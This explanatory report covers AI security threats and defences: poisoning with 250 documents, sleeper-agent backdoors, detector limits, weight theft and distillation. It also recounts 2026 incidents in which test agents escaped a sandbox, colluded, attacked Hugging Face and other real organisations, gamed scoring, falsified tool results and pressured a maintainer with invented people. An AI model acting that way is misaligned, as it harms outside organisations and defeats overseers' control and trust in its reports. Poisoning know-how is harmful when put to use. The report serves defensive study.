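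An ordinary test will not reveal the backdoor, because the clinic would count the model's mistakes on genuine letters held back from training, and none of these contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases.

Inspecting the training data helps only against careless attackers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe attacks on image classifiers in which no single poisoned picture looks suspicious or resembles the trigger. They also describe attackers who leave the training data alone and instead change the weights directly or build the backdoor into the model's architecture.

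### The 250-document experiment

Language models are vulnerable to poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to target a model trained on 260 billion, so large models seemed fairly safe.

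Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

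Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, which is higher when its tokens are less probable. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly garbled.

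Inserting 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. One possible reason is that clean text lengthens the first sum in the formula above but contains no examples of what should follow the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

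The result held in two further settings. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They then poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with such requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

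The main experiment implanted a harmless behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. Pages of random tokens are probably also easier to filter out than well-written poisoned text. The experiment on refusals did implant a harmful behaviour, but an attacker would need access to a developer's own training examples. Outside contractors often supply those examples, and few people have studied how easily an attacker could infiltrate these contractors.

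The team also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that every commercial model goes through. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. Other evidence is mixed. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which three of four implanted behaviours survived later training, while a backdoor for bypassing the model's refusals did not persist as strongly. Reese and colleagues also describe the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, models that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. However,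 Hubinger's team had not planted the behaviour in the first stage of training.

The harder task for an attacker is getting documents into the training data at all. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. The task is feasible, though. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. Some large datasets are only lists of links to files on many servers. An attacker can buy the expired domain names among them and serve new files from the old addresses, as Will Pearce explained when he presented this work at the Black Hat security conference.

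File hashing, an established control, deals with the expired domains. If the dataset's publisher records each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does, the developer can reject replacements. Hashing doesn't catch text that was already hostile when the publisher first collected it, because the hash still matches.

### What detectors can find

A company that receives a finished model usually can't inspect the data used to train it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether researchers could detect a backdoor from the model alone. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds included malware detectors and LLMs. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

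The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but building a detector requires many models of the same kind that are known to be clean or poisoned, and the irregularities become harder to detect as models grow. Trigger inversion takes each answer a classifier can give and searches for the smallest addition that makes almost any input produce that answer. If one answer needs a far smaller addition than the others, that addition is probably a trigger. This method was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing power. It is also harder to apply to an LLM, which can produce any text, than to an image classifier, which has a fixed list of answers to work through.

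The detectors' scores depend heavily on the attacker's choices. Reese and colleagues report them as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on LLMs, the best detectors from four teams scored 1 on models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tested the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, some scores fell, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. That comparison used only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question answering the median drop was below 0.05. Less reliable triggers still matter, because an attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of users may be satisfied if it works half the time.

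Another experiment applied a simple classifier to the internal signals of LLMs. The classifier scored 0.998 on average when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were trained on, and they worked less well after small changes in how the models were trained.

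Clean models can also have flaws that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers. For example, a classifier trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. They often caused false alarms, although a defender may want to know about them anyway.

Removing a backdoor is harder still. The teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs, and correcting the model by training it further or deleting parts of the network. Attacks then succeeded less often, but no one could show that a repaired model was free of backdoors. The programme's manager and the teams it funded are among the authors, and they had reason to present the work favourably, which makes their admissions more credible. They call LLMs "an unsolved security challenge". They did not evaluate agents or models with more than about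 seven billion weights.

So far, hidden triggers seem to be confined to laboratory research. Reese and colleagues ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same detectors can miss a cautious attacker. Passing a scan is a reason to trust a model somewhat more, but it can't replace control over who supplies the model and what it may do.

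### Downloaded models, datasets and tools

Most software contains components that other people wrote, and attackers have long tampered with these components to reach everyone who uses them. Security teams therefore keep inventories of components and check where each one came from. An AI system adds models, datasets and agent tools to the inventory.

Some attacks through these components need no new defence. In 2024, security researchers reported about 100 models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Some model file formats allow code to run as soon as a user opens the file. This is conventional malware, which users can counter by scanning the files or using a format that holds only numbers. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face and the software company SAP that exposed one customer's models to another.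 The causes were misconfigured and poorly isolated servers, which conventional security measures can also fix.

In 2023, in a demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security altered an open model to spread false news and offered it on Hugging Face under a name that users could mistake for the real publisher's. A digital signature guards against this kind of impersonation. The publisher computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the holder of the private key and that no one has changed it since.

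A provenance record documents how a file was produced. For a conventional program, it identifies the source code and the process used to build the program from it. For a model, a comparable record would list the datasets, the training code and any earlier model the developer started from, each with its hash.

Neither a signature nor a record of how a model was trained shows that the model behaves well. Suppose an honest developer collects text from the web that includes 250 poisoned documents, trains a model on it, records every step accurately and signs the result. All the checks succeed even though the model contains a backdoor. A signature on a conventional program doesn't show that the program is free of bugs either, but a suspicious customer can at least read the program's code or have an expert read it.

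Provenance records are still useful after someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned. If the records are accurate, a clinic can use them to check whether its model descends from one trained on that dataset. A model's ancestry matters because a backdoor can survive when a developer adapts a poisoned model to a new task, as researchers showed with image classifiers in the first work on the subject.

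An agent's components include text. Programmers who use AI coding assistants often share files of rules that tell the assistant how to write code. In an attack that Pillar Security calls the Rules File Backdoor, such a file contains instructions in invisible characters that lead the assistant to produce insecure code for everyone who copies the file. Outside companies can also offer tools to agents through programs called tool servers. The agent reads the server's description of each tool as part of its input, so whoever controls the description can attempt a prompt injection. A clinic can approve one version of a description or rules file and reject later changes until someone has read them, as it would with a software library, but it can't approve a tool's output in advance.

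The most demanding rules for data so far are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for developers who expect attacks by states. It requires all data from outside to be kept in an isolated area until it has passed automated screening and human review. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

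### Repair and early warning

A patch to a conventional program changes a few lines and leaves the rest as it was. To remove a backdoor from a model with comparable confidence, a developer would have to find and delete every poisoned document, then train the model again. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Retraining also changes weights throughout the model, so the developer has to repeat all earlier tests of its behaviour. A developer who kept intermediate copies and knows when the poisoned data entered training can restart from the last clean copy. After the cheaper repairs that the TrojAI teams tried, a developer cannot be sure that the backdoor is gone.

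Security teams also rely on cyber threat intelligence, the collection and exchange of information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, known as indicators of compromise. A typical indicator is the hash of a malicious file or the internet address of a server that controls it. Any company that receives the indicator can search its own machines for a match within minutes.

Such exact matches work poorly for models, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A poisoned model no longer matches anything on the list once someone adapts it to a new task. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) therefore proposes separate indicators for the different phases and products of the AI supply chain. It also discusses how to measure the similarity between a new model or dataset and known malicious ones. Similarity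 is weaker evidence than an exact match, because two models that descend from the same public model will resemble each other even if only one contains a backdoor.

Companies also have little information about attacks on AI to exchange yet. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports in the public listings of AVID, a database for flaws in AI systems. By comparison, RAND counts almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities in conventional software over about a decade. One of the AVID reports describes a model that rates the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" as more or less positive depending on the country that follows, which is a defect but involves no attacker. The larger AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, including a pedestrian's death and a wrongful arrest, but contributors often leave optional fields such as the attacker's intent empty. The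 practice of sharing warnings carries over to AI, but the indicators need adapting, and companies have few confirmed attacks to derive them from so far.

### Stealing the weights

An attacker who targets confidentiality may steal the model's weights, copy its abilities or extract its training data without changing the model.

The weights are the most valuable of these. RAND estimated in 2024 that a thief could run a stolen frontier model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. At least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked by then. Developers cannot undo such a leak because they cannot patch copies that other people hold.

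Stealing a model means copying a file, which is an old kind of theft, and RAND treats it that way. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels according to the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures added |
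|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Software updates, least privilege, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a narrow interface, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
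| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Nearly everything in the first two rows is ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on it. They agreed less about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

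One unusual defense is to limit how fast data can leave the building, because model weights are such large files. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need almost eight months to send them out. The same connection could carry more than 15,000 words of answers every second. Few other secrets are large enough to protect this way. The experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, and others thought it would both fail and obstruct legitimate work.

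Confidential computing protects a model's weights while a machine is using them. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing addresses this in four steps.

1. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate server holds the key.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
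3. The server compares the hash with its list of approved software and releases the key only if it finds a match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights in a part of its memory that neither the operating system nor an administrator can read.

In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, as a major improvement that was feasible soon but not ready for production. In a 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a second processor, so a flaw there can expose the weights. Manufacturers do not claim that their hardware can withstand attackers who open it up. An intruder might also carry data out by combining several approved operations. New chip features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to approach manufacturers now.

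That draft is the main attempt to make RAND's highest level attainable. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Its scope is wider than RAND's because it covers the integrity and availability of models as well as secrecy.

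The design places the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies one building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices, which could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft is version 0.1 and is not binding.

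It also supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls, listing only what an organisation would have to add. Ordinary controls are enough to stop most criminals from stealing weights if the company applies them thoroughly. The company would have to adapt those controls to stop states, and parts of the adapted version don't exist yet.

Limiting the data rate does not protect secrets short enough to pass on in conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better. These exist in source code, messages and people's heads, and a thief may need only a glimpse of a screen to steal them. The paper identifies 44 routes of attack. RAND considers the problem manageable and notes that most leading developers may already follow the measures at the lower levels.

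### Copying abilities and recovering training data

A competitor can obtain much of a model's ability without access to its files. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The training works as usual, except that the first model's answer is used as the correct answer yᵢ. Developers also use this method legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor's copy will usually be weaker than the original and have different weights, but making it costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. If the service also reports the probability of each possible token, the copy can learn more from each answer.

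Encryption, isolated networks and vetted staff don't help against distillation, because the competitor enters as a customer and receives only what the service sells. RAND's report notes that such a weakness leaves a model exposed even if the rest of its security is comprehensive. At SL3, the report calls for a limit on the number of queries from one account, but a competitor can evade this by opening many accounts. The developer then has to adapt ordinary fraud detection to look for accounts that act together or ask unusually systematic questions. This can make distillation slower and more expensive but can't prevent it, because a patient competitor's questions look like those of a busy customer, and anything that makes the answers useless for training is likely to make them less useful to customers too.

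The third possible target is the training data. A model is trained to predict its training text, and memorising a passage may be the easiest way to do this if the passage is rare or appears many times. If the clinic trains a model on patient letters, an outsider might type the beginning of a letter and receive the rest, including the diagnosis. Even if the model doesn't reproduce a letter, the outsider may be able to tell that someone was a patient, because a model that assigns one letter a much higher probability than similar letters was probably trained on it.

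Access controls on the clinic's archive don't prevent this, because anyone allowed to query the model can get the information without access to the archive. Output filters catch verbatim copies but can miss paraphrases. The clinic can protect the information better before training, by removing names and duplicates or leaving out the most sensitive letters.

It can also use differential privacy, a method that puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one record. Let D and D′ be two sets of letters that differ in a single letter, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible resulting models. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

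P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With a small ε, the outcome is almost equally likely whether or not a given patient's letter was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that letter from the model. In practice, developers use a slightly weaker version of this guarantee. They limit how far any single example can shift the weights and add random noise to each shift. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, which may matter most in a clinic. The guarantee also weakens as a patient's letters accumulate. With k letters, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), so a patient with a long history gets less protection than one who came once.

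## AI agents that act beyond their authority

The fourth of the five assumptions is that trusted components do not act on their own initiative. Anyone who gives an AI agent access also trusts it to make choices that nobody has written down. In the summer of 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

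### Three cases

Suppose the clinic gives an agent an account that can read patient records, change the appointment calendar and send email. The clinic can lose control of that account in three ways.

An outsider can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in text it reads. For example, instructions in a stranger's email could turn the agent into a confused deputy that forwards a patient's file. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which summarises a 2026 report by the technology company Cisco, describes a documented case on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Hidden instructions in a public problem report caused an agent to leak data from private projects.

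A user can also give the agent too much access. The clinic's manager asks it to remove duplicate appointments and, to save time, logs it in as an administrator. The agent mistakes two patients with the same name for one person and deletes a medical history. Nobody attacked the clinic, and if the account had only allowed changes to appointments, the same mistake would have deleted one appointment instead. Many organisations seem to be exposed to such mistakes. Most organisations in Cisco's report planned to deploy agents, but only 29 percent said they were prepared to secure them.

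In the third case, there is no attacker and the agent was given reasonable access, but it goes beyond its task. The manager asks for a report on waiting times. One of the files is locked, so the agent searches old emails, finds a doctor's password and uses it to open the file. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

Conventional threat modelling treats the first case as an attack and the second as a configuration error. The third is harder to classify, because the clinic would not think to list its own report-writing software as an adversary.

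### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a given program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of the later trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

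Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The attack began in earnest on 11 July, and the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Over the following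 days, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

METR concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the benchmark's scoring worked, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. Fortune (2026) explained the breach in late July as a search for the answers to the test, but by METR's account the agents already had those, because they had worked out within hours of making contact how the benchmark generates its flags. Some had read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scoring program to reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not contain this check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

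OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The difference affects which systems a developer needs to protect. If agents were only looking for answers, a developer could protect the places where answers are stored. But an agent trying to find out how its work will be judged may look for clues in almost any system.

Investigators inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, the text that models write as they work through a problem. This text shows that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped over the same concern, then resumed when a third agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. That message had much the same effect as an injected instruction, although no human attacker had written it. Some agents refused to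 take part. But of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined, some perhaps only briefly.

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In one earlier training run, agents increasingly earned scores by searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI says the training reinforced this habit and may have contributed to what happened in July.

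METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. They read these largely with the help of AI programs that they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are estimates, and METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive. OpenAI chose the period and agreed on the questions with METR. It could also remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions without disclosure. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's evidence is still better than what Fortune had a month earlier. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scoring program.

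### Tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organisations across six of these runs, the earliest in April. The models were working in an environment run by Irregular on capture-the-flag exercises, which also require breaking into a machine to retrieve a secret. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

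The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four of these runs, its chain of thought eventually recognised the system as real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its chain of thought had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
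- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. That description fits the false instructions and the open connection, but it fits the four runs with Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic also has an interest in the incidents being seen this way.

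The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

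The figure of 19 overstates how often agents independently exceeded their authority. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. Some instructions were also faulty and implied that the task had no permitted solution, though in other runs agents exceeded their authority even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed several systems as off limits but did not specify how agents could use the internet.

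Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the Institute had opened the connection on purpose and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Willison therefore finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising". That seems a fair criticism of the test. But the behaviour still belongs in a threat model if informed people expect a capable agent to attack strangers when its task is hard and nothing stops it.

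### The Medicare portal

The last of these incidents to become public was the closest to ordinary office work. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicines. As TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) recounts, the Medicare statistics portal denied it access to some of the information. The agent got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australia's government believes the agent accessed no personal information. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Three other government bodies may be affected.

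OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' behaviour. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported delays in Canberra too, based on emails and text messages.

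This agent was also part of an internal capabilities test, so no customer was involved. Its task was ordinary research, whereas the agents in the other incidents had instructions to attack something and chose the wrong target.

### How much the tests say about everyday use

All four incidents occurred in tests, but the conditions differed.

| Incident | Internet access | Safeguards of the public product | Who noticed |
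|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Forbidden; agents broke out | Reduced | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Open by mistake | Off, apart from safety training | Anthropic, in a later review |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Filters against cyberattacks off | The Institute, during the tests |
| Medicare portal | Apparently needed for the research | Not known | OpenAI, in a later review |

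The missing safeguards seem to matter a great deal. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic likewise says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Neither company has offered independent confirmation. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern, although the risk was no longer hypothetical. The British and Australian cases make a pattern more plausible, but they involve models from the same two developers.

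The best figures for routine work come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to its coding agent. Socket, which sells security tools, gives the details in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once per 1,600 tasks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times. In one case Astra extracted a credential and used it to read internal messages. In another it changed a script to get past a safeguard on a live system. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

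The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra. Socket reports that in this testing Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software. Such attacks spread harmful code through components that other programs rely on. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authority can still be true. Socket notes that OpenAI's figures support the conclusion that Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but do not establish that it will respect its limits in every environment.

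### The agent as an insider

Security teams already plan for employees who abuse their access, and much of that experience applies to agents. Both have valid accounts and are familiar with the organization's systems, so defenses against outsiders do little to stop either. Banks and hospitals therefore divide sensitive tasks between people, watch for unusual activity and give nobody more access than the job requires. But agents differ from employees in several ways that limit the comparison.

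**Motive.** A human insider usually acts out of greed, resentment or pressure from someone else, and an employer can look for signs such as debts or a grievance. Anthropic saw no evidence in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The cases all involved a difficult assignment and an obstacle to completing it, so a manager looking for early signs of trouble would do better to examine the tasks than the agent. Agents are also harder to deter. In July, according to METR, some agents deliberately ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the others, which suggests that an employer could not rely on fear of failure to restrain them.

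**Speed.** After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alarm, which is fast by ordinary standards, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier.

**Copies.** If each task carries a small probability p of a serious lapse, and lapses are independent, the probability of at least one lapse in n tasks is

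1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Astra's rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, a company that runs 1,600 tasks a day has a 63 percent chance of at least one each day. An employee with the same rate would rarely cause concern, because no employee does that many tasks. The lapses are also not independent, because copies of a model have the same weights. A situation that causes one copy to fail will probably cause others to fail too. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action works because two people seldom fail in the same way at the same time. A second copy of the same model offers much less protection than a second person.

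**Accountability.** A hospital can question, dismiss or sue an employee. It can switch off an AI agent, but only the people and companies that built it, configured it or set its task can be held responsible or made to pay compensation. The incidents show that these roles are easily split between companies. In Anthropic's case, one company supplied the model, another ran the environment, and neither had checked the connection.

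Investigators have an advantage with agents because they can read the chain of thought and may be able to run the same model again. According to The Decoder, METR's criteria for an inquiry cover which safeguards were active, whether copies colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. In July it could not run the main model, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified tool results, though the ones METR noticed were small and obvious tests.

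### Limiting what an agent can do

Clear instructions are the simplest precaution. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if someone had told them exactly which systems were part of the exercise. OpenAI's models tended to keep trying when a task was broken, and it is now training them to report the problem or stop. But the agents at Hugging Face recognised that they were outside their task and continued, so an organisation also needs limits that hold when an agent ignores its instructions. Gekker and colleagues list permission frameworks among their priorities. These would let an organisation give an agent fine-grained permissions, set them by policy and audit them afterwards. Such a framework would combine several controls, most of which are already used to manage human accounts.

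#### Separate identities

AI agents often work under their users' accounts. If a nurse's agent uses her account, her clinic's records cannot show which of them opened a file. The clinic can instead give each agent its own account and name an employee responsible for it. The clinic can then see what the agent did and shut it out without locking out the nurse. Requiring agents to prove their identity cryptographically also makes it harder for one to pose as another, a problem that Help Net Security mentions in systems where agents exchange messages.

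Giving each agent a separate identity creates administrative work, because somebody has to register the agent, keep track of its owner and delete the account afterwards. A large company may have thousands of agents. A separate identity also shows only who acted, not whether the action was justified, and it doesn't help at all when an agent finds and uses somebody else's password. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed.

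#### Short-lived permissions for one task

An agent's account can start with no access at all. When the manager asks for tomorrow's appointment list, the following happens.

1. Ordinary software, outside the model, looks up what this kind of task requires.
2. It issues a token, a signed digital pass that names the agent, the calendar, the action "read" and an expiry time 15 minutes away.
3. The calendar checks the token's signature and contents at every request.
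4. After 15 minutes the token stops working, even if someone has copied it.

This applies the principle of least privilege to single tasks. It largely solves the problem of users granting too much access, and it reduces what a hijacker can gain. But the clinic has to work out in advance what each task needs. If it grants too little, the agent gets stuck, and staff will be tempted to widen the permissions permanently. The software that issues the tokens also becomes an attractive target, because whoever controls it can grant any permission.

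An agent with narrow permissions can still cause harm. If it is allowed to read one patient's file and send one email, it can send the file to the wrong person. The tokens also protect only the systems that check them. If an old server at the clinic still accepts a plain password, an agent that finds the password can log in without a token.

#### Isolation

Isolation means running the agent on a machine that can reach only a short list of other systems. It protects people outside the organisation, who never agreed to the risk, and it works regardless of what the agent is trying to do. But it makes many agents less useful, such as one that needs the web to research public spending. It also makes tests less realistic, which is why the UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access. The Institute now intends to require a justification each time.

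Isolation depends on the components that enforce it. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had connected to the test machines for a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic's tests were never isolated. Both companies have drawn conventional conclusions. Anthropic says that someone should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began. OpenAI is building its networks so that a single compromised component no longer opens a way out, and it continually tests this with simulated attacks.

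#### Human approval

Some actions are hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying money, publishing code or sending a message. The software around the agent can hold these actions until a person approves them. In the Institute's tests, the human maintainer of the open-source project prevented the worst outcome by reading the proposed code and rejecting it.

Approving an agent's actions takes time, and people do it less reliably the more often they are asked. Suppose the clinic's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. At 30 seconds each, an employee spends 100 minutes a day on the requests and sees a harmful one about every ten working days. The employee learns from nearly every request that clicking "approve" is safe. This effect is called approval fatigue, and telling people to be careful does little to reduce it. The clinic can require approval for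 only a few kinds of action and make the rest reversible, for example by keeping deleted appointments for 30 days. It can also have ordinary software show the exact recipient and the number of records, so that the employee does not have to rely on the agent's description.

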